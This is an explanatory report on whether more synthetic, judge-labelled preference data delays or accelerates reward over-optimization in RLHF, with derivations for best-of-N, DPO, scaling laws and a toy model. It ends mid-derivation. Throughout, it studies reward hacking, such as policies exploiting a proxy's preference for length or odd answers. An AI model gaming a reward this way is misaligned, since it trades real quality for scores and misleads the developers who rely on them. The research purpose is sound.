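# Does more synthetic preference data delay or accelerate reward hacking?

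## What preference data is and how over-optimization is measured

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, with the better response marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. Developers use these pairs late in a language model's training, once the model can already follow instructions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model further to produce responses that score well.

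The learned score, called the proxy reward, is only an estimate of quality. Beyond some amount of training, it keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is the measurable form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy by exploiting its errors.

In synthetic preference data, models rather than people produce the labels, and usually the responses too. It is an open question whether more of this data delays over-optimization or accelerates it. More labels might make the reward model more accurate and so delay over-optimization. They might instead train the reward model to reproduce the labelling model's mistakes more closely. Or the number of pairs might matter less than which pairs are used.

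The question matters in practice because synthetic pairs are much cheaper than human-labelled ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30, counting only annotators' pay, and that of a synthetic pair at 1.0 cent for general helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization. A thousand dollars buys 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

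### How a synthetic pair is made

Banerjee and colleagues built a typical preference-data pipeline. An 8-billion-parameter language model first writes the user's side of a conversation, working from a randomly drawn description of a person so that the prompts vary. The same model then answers the final turn twice, with different random seeds. A larger judge model, Qwen-3-32B, reads the conversation and ranks the two responses. The researchers collect 32 rankings per pair, shuffling the order of the responses, and label the majority winner as chosen. They discard ties.

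Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 that the helpfulness set cost. Using one verdict for each pair instead of 32 would reduce the cost to about 0.05 cents per pair.

Collecting 32 verdicts per pair makes the labels more stable. On average, 92 per cent of the verdicts agreed with the majority on helpfulness and 88 per cent on summarization. But as Banerjee and colleagues note, a judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. Repeated voting reduces random label noise, meaning errors that are independent from pair to pair and tend to cancel out. It does not reduce systematic judge error, which favours the same features every time. For example, a judge biased towards long answers will pick the long answer in most of its 32 verdicts on one pair and do the same on the next.

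The candidates in this pipeline came from one model, and the researchers used the pairs to train three others. Many pipelines instead use on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained, so that the labels cover the kind of text that model produces.

### What "more data" can mean

A dataset of this kind can grow in at least five ways: more prompts, more pairs per prompt, more candidate responses per prompt, more models writing the responses, and more judges. Two datasets of similar size can differ enormously in these respects. The second column below describes the data from an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which this report discusses again later.

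| | Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in total | about 105,000 | 300,000 |
| Prompts | about 105,000 | 1,000 |
| Pairs per prompt | 1 | 300 |
| Candidates per prompt | 2 | 600 |
| Models writing responses | 1 | 1 |
| Judges | 1, with 32 verdicts per pair | 1 |

The second dataset has about three times as many pairs as the first but a hundredth as many prompts. Aouad and colleagues vary its size from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 pairs for each, so their smallest set covers two prompts. Their results therefore don't cover the effect of adding more pairs per prompt.

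For a fixed prompt, 300 labels can compare 600 responses in separate pairs, as in this experiment, or compare 25 responses each with every other. Separate pairs cover more text, but comparing every pair among 25 responses gives a full ranking of them that can tolerate some wrong labels.

A dataset can also use more than one judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, lists sixteen models that supplied labels, several of them with web search. A second judge reduces systematic error only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

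### From pairs to a trained model

Most methods assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one unit wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of two wins 88 per cent. To fit a reward model, a developer takes a pretrained language model, swaps its output layer for one that yields a single number, and minimizes the average over the dataset of

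−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss on human comparisons of summaries. The formula stays the same when a model supplies the labels.

Liu and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so a learned reward has no natural zero and experimenters have to set one. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. The fit therefore tends to give weight to any feature that reliably separates the two, including artefacts, which are features such as length or format that predict the label without making the response better.

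Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved. It is the average, over responses sampled from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At 1 nat, a typical response from the trained model is about 2.7 times as probable under that model as it was at the start. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data.

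Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it vanishes from the difference. Substituting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss yields a loss on the language model itself:

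−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), acts as a proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) showed that over-optimization occurs in DPO too, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality.

Best-of-N involves no training of the language model at all: draw N responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This also shifts the output distribution, and the size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in the ranking. For a single draw u is uniform. For the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, and since log u then averages −1/N, the result is

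KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Each further doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats.

The calculation assumes that no response turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is close for long responses that are each very improbable, as long as N is not too large, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

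### The gold-and-proxy experiment

To detect over-optimization, an experimenter needs a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, then asked human labellers to compare the output with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores correlated negatively with the labellers' preferences.

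Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, which stands for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the language model, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest to serve as proxies. They then optimized against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. They set the starting model's average reward to zero and scaled the gold reward to unit variance, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation.

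Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer and larger models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any tested N for each training-set size. In one variant, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed a third of the labels.

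For synthetic data this design has a serious limit. The gold model labels the pairs and also grades the result, so the judge is right by definition. Even the noisy variant contains only random errors. In a real pipeline the proxy's error has two parts:

quality − proxy = (quality − judge) + (judge − proxy)

More labels can shrink the second part but not the first, which is in the labels themselves. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, writing that AI feedback changes the target of training to another model's approximation of human values. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it has no mismatch between labels and human intent. Their finding that more data gives higher gold rewards and less over-optimization therefore holds for a judge without systematic error, and applying it to a fallible judge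 requires further argument.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows a simple curve in each case. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each proxy, the gain over the starting model is

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-N form, chosen from data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form fits well except near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

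In the best-of-N curve, a is the initial slope. Ordinary noise accounts for part of the gap between the proxy's gain and the gold gain. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting on the proxy raises the gold reward by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the proxy's gain, which is half when the variances are equal. In this case the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never turns down. The downturn, which b governs, must therefore have another cause, and Gao and colleagues expect it to be mostly responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

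The peak, the highest gold reward on the curve, comes from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-N,

R′(d) = a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b) and R = a²/(4b)

Take a = 1 and b = 0.2. The peak lies at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or an N of about 1,400, and the gain there is 1.25. Halving b to 0.1 doubles both numbers, to d = 5 and a gain of 2.5. The divergence at the peak quadruples to 25 nats, because it is the square of d, and reaching that by best-of-N would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. A good enough proxy can thus push its peak beyond any N that an experimenter will try, and the highest point in the data is then just the edge of the tested range. (One caption in Gao and colleagues gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score. That expression is the peak's location. Its height is a²/(4b).)

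For reinforcement learning,

R′(d) = a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1) and R = b·e^(a/b − 1)

Here the location of the peak depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering b by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. A small error in the fitted b therefore causes a large error in the predicted location.

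True reward is not guaranteed to peak as optimization strengthens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for a class of sampling methods and under certain assumptions, that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That point can be a peak or a trough, where quality falls first and then recovers.

### Three ways to measure a delay

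More data can change the KL divergence at which the peak occurs, the peak's height, and the number of training steps needed to reach it. In the simplest sense, more data delays over-optimization if the peak moves to a larger KL divergence and accelerates it if the peak moves to a smaller one. The peak's height and the number of steps don't necessarily rise or fall with that divergence.

When both a and b change, the peak can come later but be lower. The best-of-N proxy above (a = 1, b = 0.2) peaks at 6.25 nats with a gain of 1.25. A second proxy with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 peaks at 9 nats with a gain of 0.9. Judged by the peak's location, the second proxy delays over-optimization, but it gives a worse model at the peak.

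The number of training steps needed to reach the peak depends on how fast d grows as well as on the value of d at the peak. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues observed that the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows about in proportion to steps. This rate depends on both the reward model and the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives the starting model's responses nearly equal scores, both the proxy and the true reward rise slowly, and that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily make training faster. Suppose extra data doubles the distance to the peak, from d = 2.5 to d = 5, but also sharpens the scores so that d grows by 0.02 per step instead of 0.005. The peak then arrives after 250 steps instead of 500, so the data has accelerated over-optimization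 measured in steps, even though it has delayed it measured in nats.

Peak locations can also be compared only within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a peak at 20 nats under reinforcement learning is not meaningfully later than a peak at 6 nats under best-of-N.

The relevant measurement depends on how a developer decides when to stop training. With a trustworthy gold measure, such as regular human ratings, the developer can stop at the peak, so only the peak's height matters. Without one, the developer trains to a preset divergence or number of steps, and the gold reward at that point matters instead. At 9 nats, the second proxy reaches its peak gold reward of 0.9, while the first is past its peak but still gives 1.2. The second proxy, which peaks later, produces the better model only beyond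 16 nats, where the two curves cross.

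## The case that more labels postpone over-optimization

A reward model trained on few pairs makes many mistakes because its sample is small. Some phrase or layout happens to appear more often in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and the reward model learns to score it highly. Optimization then favours responses with that feature. With more pairs these accidental patterns fade, so the reward model should stay accurate as the policy moves further from the starting model, and the gold reward should peak later.

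Suppose a phrase has no effect on quality and appears in just one of the two responses in 50 training pairs. By chance, the response with the phrase wins 32 of them. That is two standard deviations from an even split, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs gives the phrase a reward of log(32/18), or 0.58. With 5,000 such pairs, an equally unlikely split is about 2,571 to 2,429, which gives a reward of only 0.06, so a hundred times the data cuts the error by a factor of about ten.

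A reward model can misestimate the value of many features at once, and optimization favors the ones it overestimates most. Among 1,000 worthless features, the largest overestimate will typically exceed three standard deviations. That overestimate falls from about 0.9 with 50 preference pairs per feature to about 0.09 with 5,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put the trade-off into a formula for best-of-N. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the proxy and the true reward on responses from the starting model. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall of best-of-N against a good comparison model is at most

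C·R/N + √(N·ε²)

Here R is the largest possible reward, and C is large when the starting model rarely produces the comparison model's responses. The first term falls as N grows, because more draws make a good response more likely. The second rises, because more draws also make it more likely that the selected response is one the proxy overrates. The two terms are equal at N = (C·R/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate proxy allows a larger N. Huang and colleagues also proved that in some cases the loss actually grows like √(N·ε²).

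In standard statistical settings, with a fixed number of parameters and a correctly specified model, ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that holds for reward models, the best N grows as the cube root of M. With 500 times as many comparisons, the best number of samples would be about eight times as large, which adds 2.1 nats of KL divergence.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion for win rates with a simpler argument. Best-of-N can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N, so if the proxy misranks a fraction ε of ordinary pairs, its error rate on the selected responses is at most N·ε. Halving ε allows twice the N with the same bound. This guarantee is weak. If the proxy misranks a quarter of pairs, the bound reaches 1 at N = 4 and rules nothing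 out from there on. These results support the claim that more labels delay over-optimization, but they do not predict how long the delay will be.

There is also experimental evidence that errors peculiar to one sample matter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models against the first reward model and scored the results with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, and when they did, the second model always gave the lower score.

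Both halves came from the same labelling effort, so the gap reflects errors specific to one half or one training run. More pairs should reduce these errors. Bai and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it cannot detect errors that both reward models share.

### Dataset size in the gold-and-proxy experiment

The main early evidence on dataset size comes from Gao and colleagues. They fixed the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and trained versions of it on different numbers of comparisons, up to 90,000. They then optimized against each version with best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Under both methods, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimization.

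One prompt from their best-of-N runs, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how a 12-million-parameter proxy can fail. With 10 candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge", which received a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the setup.

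Gao and colleagues checked whether small datasets gave poor results because they also meant fewer training steps. They trained some reward models for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and others for one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. A reward model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. The extra data improved the gold score substantially, while the extra passes did not change it.

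This result strengthens the case for synthetic labels. A developer that has already trained on all of its human-labelled pairs gains little by repeating them, but a judge model can supply new pairs cheaply.

Gao and colleagues could not turn the trend into a formula. The constants a and b in their reward curves changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count but less regularly with dataset size. They did find weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or more parameters.

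### A scaling law for the number of comparisons

Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula. Measured from the starting model, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence in nats that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

They derived this from a simplified model. Each response in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response in the pool is a candidate answer with probability p. The dataset contains labels for M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy is also independent of the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The question is how far above μ a policy can get by using the labels.

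One half of the proof limits the gain by the KL budget. It uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Take f to be t times the reward's excess over μ, where t is any positive number. Under the starting model the reward is normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

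gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so no policy within the budget can gain more than this, however good its data is.

The other half limits the gain by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about the rest, whose expected reward stays at μ. Of the responses in the data, about 2pM are candidates for any given prompt. At best, a policy could identify the highest-reward response among them. The expected maximum of k normal draws is at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean, and a version of that bound gives

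gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Both limits apply, so the smaller one governs.

The second half of the proof assumes that the policy has access to the exact reward of every response in the dataset, so the logarithm comes from the thin tail of the normal distribution rather than from labelling noise or sampling error. The best of a thousand draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9. In this model, more comparisons help mainly because they cover more responses.

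Aouad and colleagues constructed a dataset that lets a policy get close to the limit. They take about √(2M) responses (774 when M = 300,000) and compare each with every other, which uses all M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked candidate that its KL budget allows. When M and K are both large, its gain is close to σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). The square root inside the logarithm halves the contribution of log M, so the gain falls short of the upper limit by at most a factor of about √2.

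The construction still works when the labels contain random noise. Each of the 774 responses takes part in 773 comparisons, so the share it wins is a good guide to its rank even when many individual labels are wrong. The loss from misranking shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with the gold model and proxies described in the previous section. The prompts came from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about a third concerned coding. They trained each proxy for one pass over its data. The largest N they tested, 8,192, corresponds to 8.0 nats.

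For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, they fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to the peak heights of ten trained models. The curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, one in √M 80.3 per cent, and a straight line in M 57.1 per cent.

The experiment therefore rules out steady growth with M, but it barely separates the two logarithmic forms, because √(log M) is almost linear in log M over this range. A paired test found no significant difference between the two forms for the smallest proxy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured √(log M).

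The returns diminish quickly in either case. The table gives the values at four of the dataset sizes.

| Comparisons (M) | Prompts | log M | √(log M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 6.4 | 2.53 |
| 4,800 | 16 | 8.5 | 2.91 |
| 38,400 | 128 | 10.6 | 3.25 |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 12.6 | 3.55 |

Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. Another increase of the same size, to 4.57, would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. In the fitted curve, equal increases in √(log M) bring equal increases in gold reward, though the reward need not rise by the same 40 per cent because the curve has a free intercept.

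The same arithmetic limits the benefit of synthetic data's lower price. If both kinds of label were equally good, spending $1,000 on synthetic pairs instead of human ones would buy 127 times as many pairs but raise √(log M) by just under a third, from 2.58 to 3.39.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The fits were nearly as good as for best-of-N. They did not train a language model against the proxies but list that as future work.

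In the noisy-label variant, 33.6 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the logarithmic shape remained. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and best-of-N, the variance explained by √(log M) fell from 99.2 to 95.1 per cent, and log M became a slightly better fit than √(log M).

Label noise that follows the Bradley–Terry formula is fairly benign. A label is wrong 38 per cent of the time when the two responses' rewards differ by 0.5, but only 5 per cent of the time when they differ by 3, so most wrong labels fall on pairs where the choice hardly matters. A real judge can also go wrong on pairs where one response is much better.

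The theory and the experiment also match less closely than the shared formula suggests. The proof that a policy can reach the limit relies on comparing every response with every other, whereas the experiment put each response in only one pair. In the theoretical model, separate pairs would limit the gain to 0.56σ however large M became, because the winner of a pair has an expected reward of 0.56σ above the mean and nothing distinguishes one winner from another.

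The test prompts and responses were also new, and the theory assigns an expected reward of μ to any response outside the dataset. The measured growth must therefore come from the reward model generalizing from one response to similar ones. The theory represents this generalization only loosely, through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of overlap between prompts. So the square-root-logarithmic law is best treated as an empirical pattern that the theory suggested, and it is most reliable within the tested range.

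### Does the peak move?

Aouad and colleagues infer from their law that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M. Growing it more slowly leaves gains unused, and growing it faster risks over-optimization. If this rule is right, more labels postpone over-optimization in the sense that the peak moves to a larger divergence. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would justify raising the budget by 6.2 nats. If squared error falls as 1/M, the formula from Huang and colleagues also gives logarithmic growth, but only a third as much.

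Under the theorem, budget beyond the limit is wasted but does not lower gold reward. The proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the labels, so any policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. Over-optimization arises because trained reward models fall short of this ideal, especially on unfamiliar responses, and the theorem does not cover that shortfall.

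The experiment does not establish the rule either, because Aouad and colleagues fitted a law only to the height of the peak. They plotted full curves for the four dataset sizes in the table above but did not report the peaks' locations.

A higher peak does not by itself show that extra data postpones over-optimization. In the best-of-N curve, the peak has height a²/(4b) and lies at d = a/(2b). Suppose extra data raises the peak by 40 per cent. If only b changed, d at the peak also rises by 40 per cent, and the divergence there nearly doubles. If a and b both rose by 40 per cent, the peak stays at the same d. Any peak beyond 8.0 nats would also lie outside the tested range.

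The older experiment is therefore closer to direct evidence of a delay. Gao and colleagues saw less over-optimization with more data directly in their curves, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but they gave no rule for how far more data moves the peak.

Even a peak that moves with log M may not move far enough for a much stronger optimizer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully understands its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy without restraint produces a safe outcome only if the proxy contains at least D/q bits of information about the true reward. q is the agent's average chance of bringing about a specified outcome, taking whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D measures how far the required level of safety lies above what the agent would achieve by maximizing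 an arbitrary reward.

A preference label supplies at most one bit. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where maximizing an arbitrary reward gives about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With q at one in a million, the proxy would need at least 2.3 million labels, and halving q would double that number. Marklund and colleagues consider the necessary amount of information prohibitive in their example of an agent that maintains a company's software.

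Their main theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another, which is far from true of language-model responses. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that generalization would probably not remove the problem. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward allows some gain if optimization is weak enough. These results are compatible with the claim that more labels allow more optimization, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that enough labels would make unlimited optimization safe.

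### More pairs or more prompts

Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, so the number of comparisons and the variety of subjects rose together. A reward model trained on two prompts may perform badly because its data covers only two subjects, however many labels there are.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of the number of questions and the number of solutions per question separately. They trained reward models on solutions to mathematics questions, each marked correct or incorrect. In one series they kept all 11,000 questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 4 or 64 answers to test problems.

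Adding questions and adding solutions per question both improved the results, but at equal dataset size, adding questions helped more. For example, 5 solutions for each of 11,000 questions gave a better reward model than 40 for each of 1,375, though both datasets contain 55,000 solutions. The advantage was larger with 64 candidates than with 4, so it grew with the strength of optimization.

Hou and colleagues used correctness labels on mathematics problems and did not measure where quality peaks, but their result suggests that part of the growth in the 2026 experiment came from new prompts. A developer who adds hundreds of new pairs to the same prompts should expect less growth than the √(log M) curve predicts.

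### Larger datasets and the judge's own errors

Evidence from a much larger dataset supports the view that small samples leave exploitable gaps. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, labeled by users' votes. They tested the models on pairs in which the rejected response had a subtle defect, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to the wrong question. At every model size, the loss on these pairs fell as a power law with the amount of training data.

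Reward hacking typically produces responses that look good but are wrong, and Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that reward models' tendency to favor them "may stem from insufficient training data". But their tests used defects that people had prepared in advance. Optimization can lead a language model to produce defects that no test set contains, so a lower loss on these pairs is only indirect evidence about the peak.

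More data did not consistently reduce the loss on tests where the correct label was a matter of subjective preference, whether a person's or a model's, even with 15 million pairs drawn from one community's votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to style. As training data grew, their models' scores depended less on features such as length, while the labels on some of the tests favoured longer or richer responses.

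The two experiments that measured gold reward after optimization could not have revealed such a mismatch, because their judge was right by definition. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out, for example, labellers who choose an option that only appears to match their intent.

The gold model also misjudged the riddle from their experiment. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy selected an answer describing a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the right answer, "A sponge", so choosing the pothole over the sponge counts as an improvement by the experiment's measure. More labels from the same gold model would only have trained the proxy to prefer the pothole more reliably.

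## The case that more labels copy the judge's errors more exactly

A reward model trained on a judge's labels learns to predict the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and more labels make its predictions more accurate. If the judge consistently favours something that doesn't improve a response, the reward model learns that preference more precisely, and optimization can exploit it more efficiently. On this view, extra synthetic data removes the accidental errors of a small sample but leaves the judge's errors in place.

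In the previous section's example, the judge had no bias toward the worthless phrase, so an unlucky sample gave it a reward of 0.58 with 50 pairs but only 0.06 with 5,000. Suppose instead that the judge is biased toward the phrase and picks the response containing it 64 per cent of the time. The estimated reward then averages about 0.58 with either number of pairs, but its standard error falls from 0.29 with 50 pairs to 0.03 with 5,000.

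The same holds for any feature under the Bradley–Terry loss. Take a pair on which the judge chooses the first response with probability p, and let d be the difference between the two rewards that the reward model assigns. The expected loss is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The loss has slope σ(d) − p, so it is smallest where σ(d) = p, or d = log(p/(1 − p)). This value depends on true quality only insofar as the judge's choices, measured by p, reflect it. With unlimited labels, a sufficiently flexible reward model reaches this value on every kind of pair in its data, provided the judge's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

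### The error that remains

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derived a formula for how far judge labels pull a single training step off course. A training step moves the model's parameters along a gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. When the gradient comes from N judge-labelled pairs alone, its expected squared distance from the gradient that unlimited human labels would give is

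B² + σ²/N

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from pair to pair, and B is the judge's bias, the distance between the average gradient under its labels and the average under human labels. Only the variance term shrinks as N grows. The two terms are equal at N = σ²/B², and beyond that point even unlimited labels could at most halve the squared error. If the judge's bias doubles, the terms become equal with a quarter as many labels.

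Human labels can reduce the remaining error because they show where the judge is wrong. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) run the judge on a set of human-labelled pairs, measure how much its labels change the DPO loss there, and subtract the difference. Under their stronger assumptions, the trained model's shortfall has one part that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of judge labels, and another that shrinks like √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν reflects how often the judge disagrees with people. A third part covers differences between the responses in the two sets. More judge labels reduce only the first part. Xia and colleagues also warn that simply mixing a few human comparisons into a large set of judge labels generally does not remove the bias.

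These formulas describe how well a model fits its data or how far it falls short after training, but not where the peak is.

### A toy model of the peak

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each response has three features: its quality q, an artefact s that the judge likes, such as length, and a feature n that stands for everything the reward model misjudges by chance. Under the starting model, all three are independent standard normal variables. The proxy and gold rewards are

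proxy = q + b·s + e·n, with b = 0.5 and e² = 1000/M

gold = q − s²/2

The judge weights the artefact half as much as quality, however many labels M it supplies, while the weight on n shrinks as M grows. Because of the term s²/2, a little extra length does almost no harm but a lot does serious damage.

For a given KL budget K, the policy with the highest proxy reward keeps the spread of each feature and shifts the averages in proportion to the proxy's weights: 1 for q, b for s and e for n. A shift of total length L costs L²/2 nats, so the budget allows L = √(2K). If t is the part of the shift that goes to quality, then

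t = √(2K/(1 + b² + e²))

The average of s moves to b·t, which raises the average of s² by b²t². The gain in gold reward over the starting model is therefore

t − b²t²/2

This is largest at t = 1/b² = 4, where the gain is 1/(2b²) = 2. At that point the average response has more of the artefact than about 98 per cent of the starting model's responses. Since e does not appear in the gain, the peak has the same height for every M. Its location does depend on e:

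K = t²(1 + b² + e²)/2 = 10 + 8e²

The peak lies at 18 nats when M = 1,000 and moves towards 10 as M grows, so optimization reaches the same peak sooner with more labels. Optimizing against a proxy trained on few labels uses part of the KL budget on n, which neither helps nor hurts. With more labels, that part goes to q and s instead, always in the same ratio.

An unlimited number of labels gives a larger gain than 1,000 labels only if training stops before about 13 nats. At 5 nats, going from 1,000 labels to an unlimited number raises the gain from 1.55 to 1.83. At 20 nats, it lowers the gain from 1.99 to 1.66. At 40 nats, the model trained with unlimited labels is no better than the starting model, while 1,000 labels still give a gain of 1.52.

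So far the chance errors have been harmless. But a feature that the reward model overrates by accident can also spoil responses when optimization pushes it far enough. Subtracting n²/2 from the gold reward as well changes the gain to t − (b² + e²)t²/2, and the peak now has

height 1/(2(b² + e²)) and location (1 + b² + e²)/(2(b² + e²)²)

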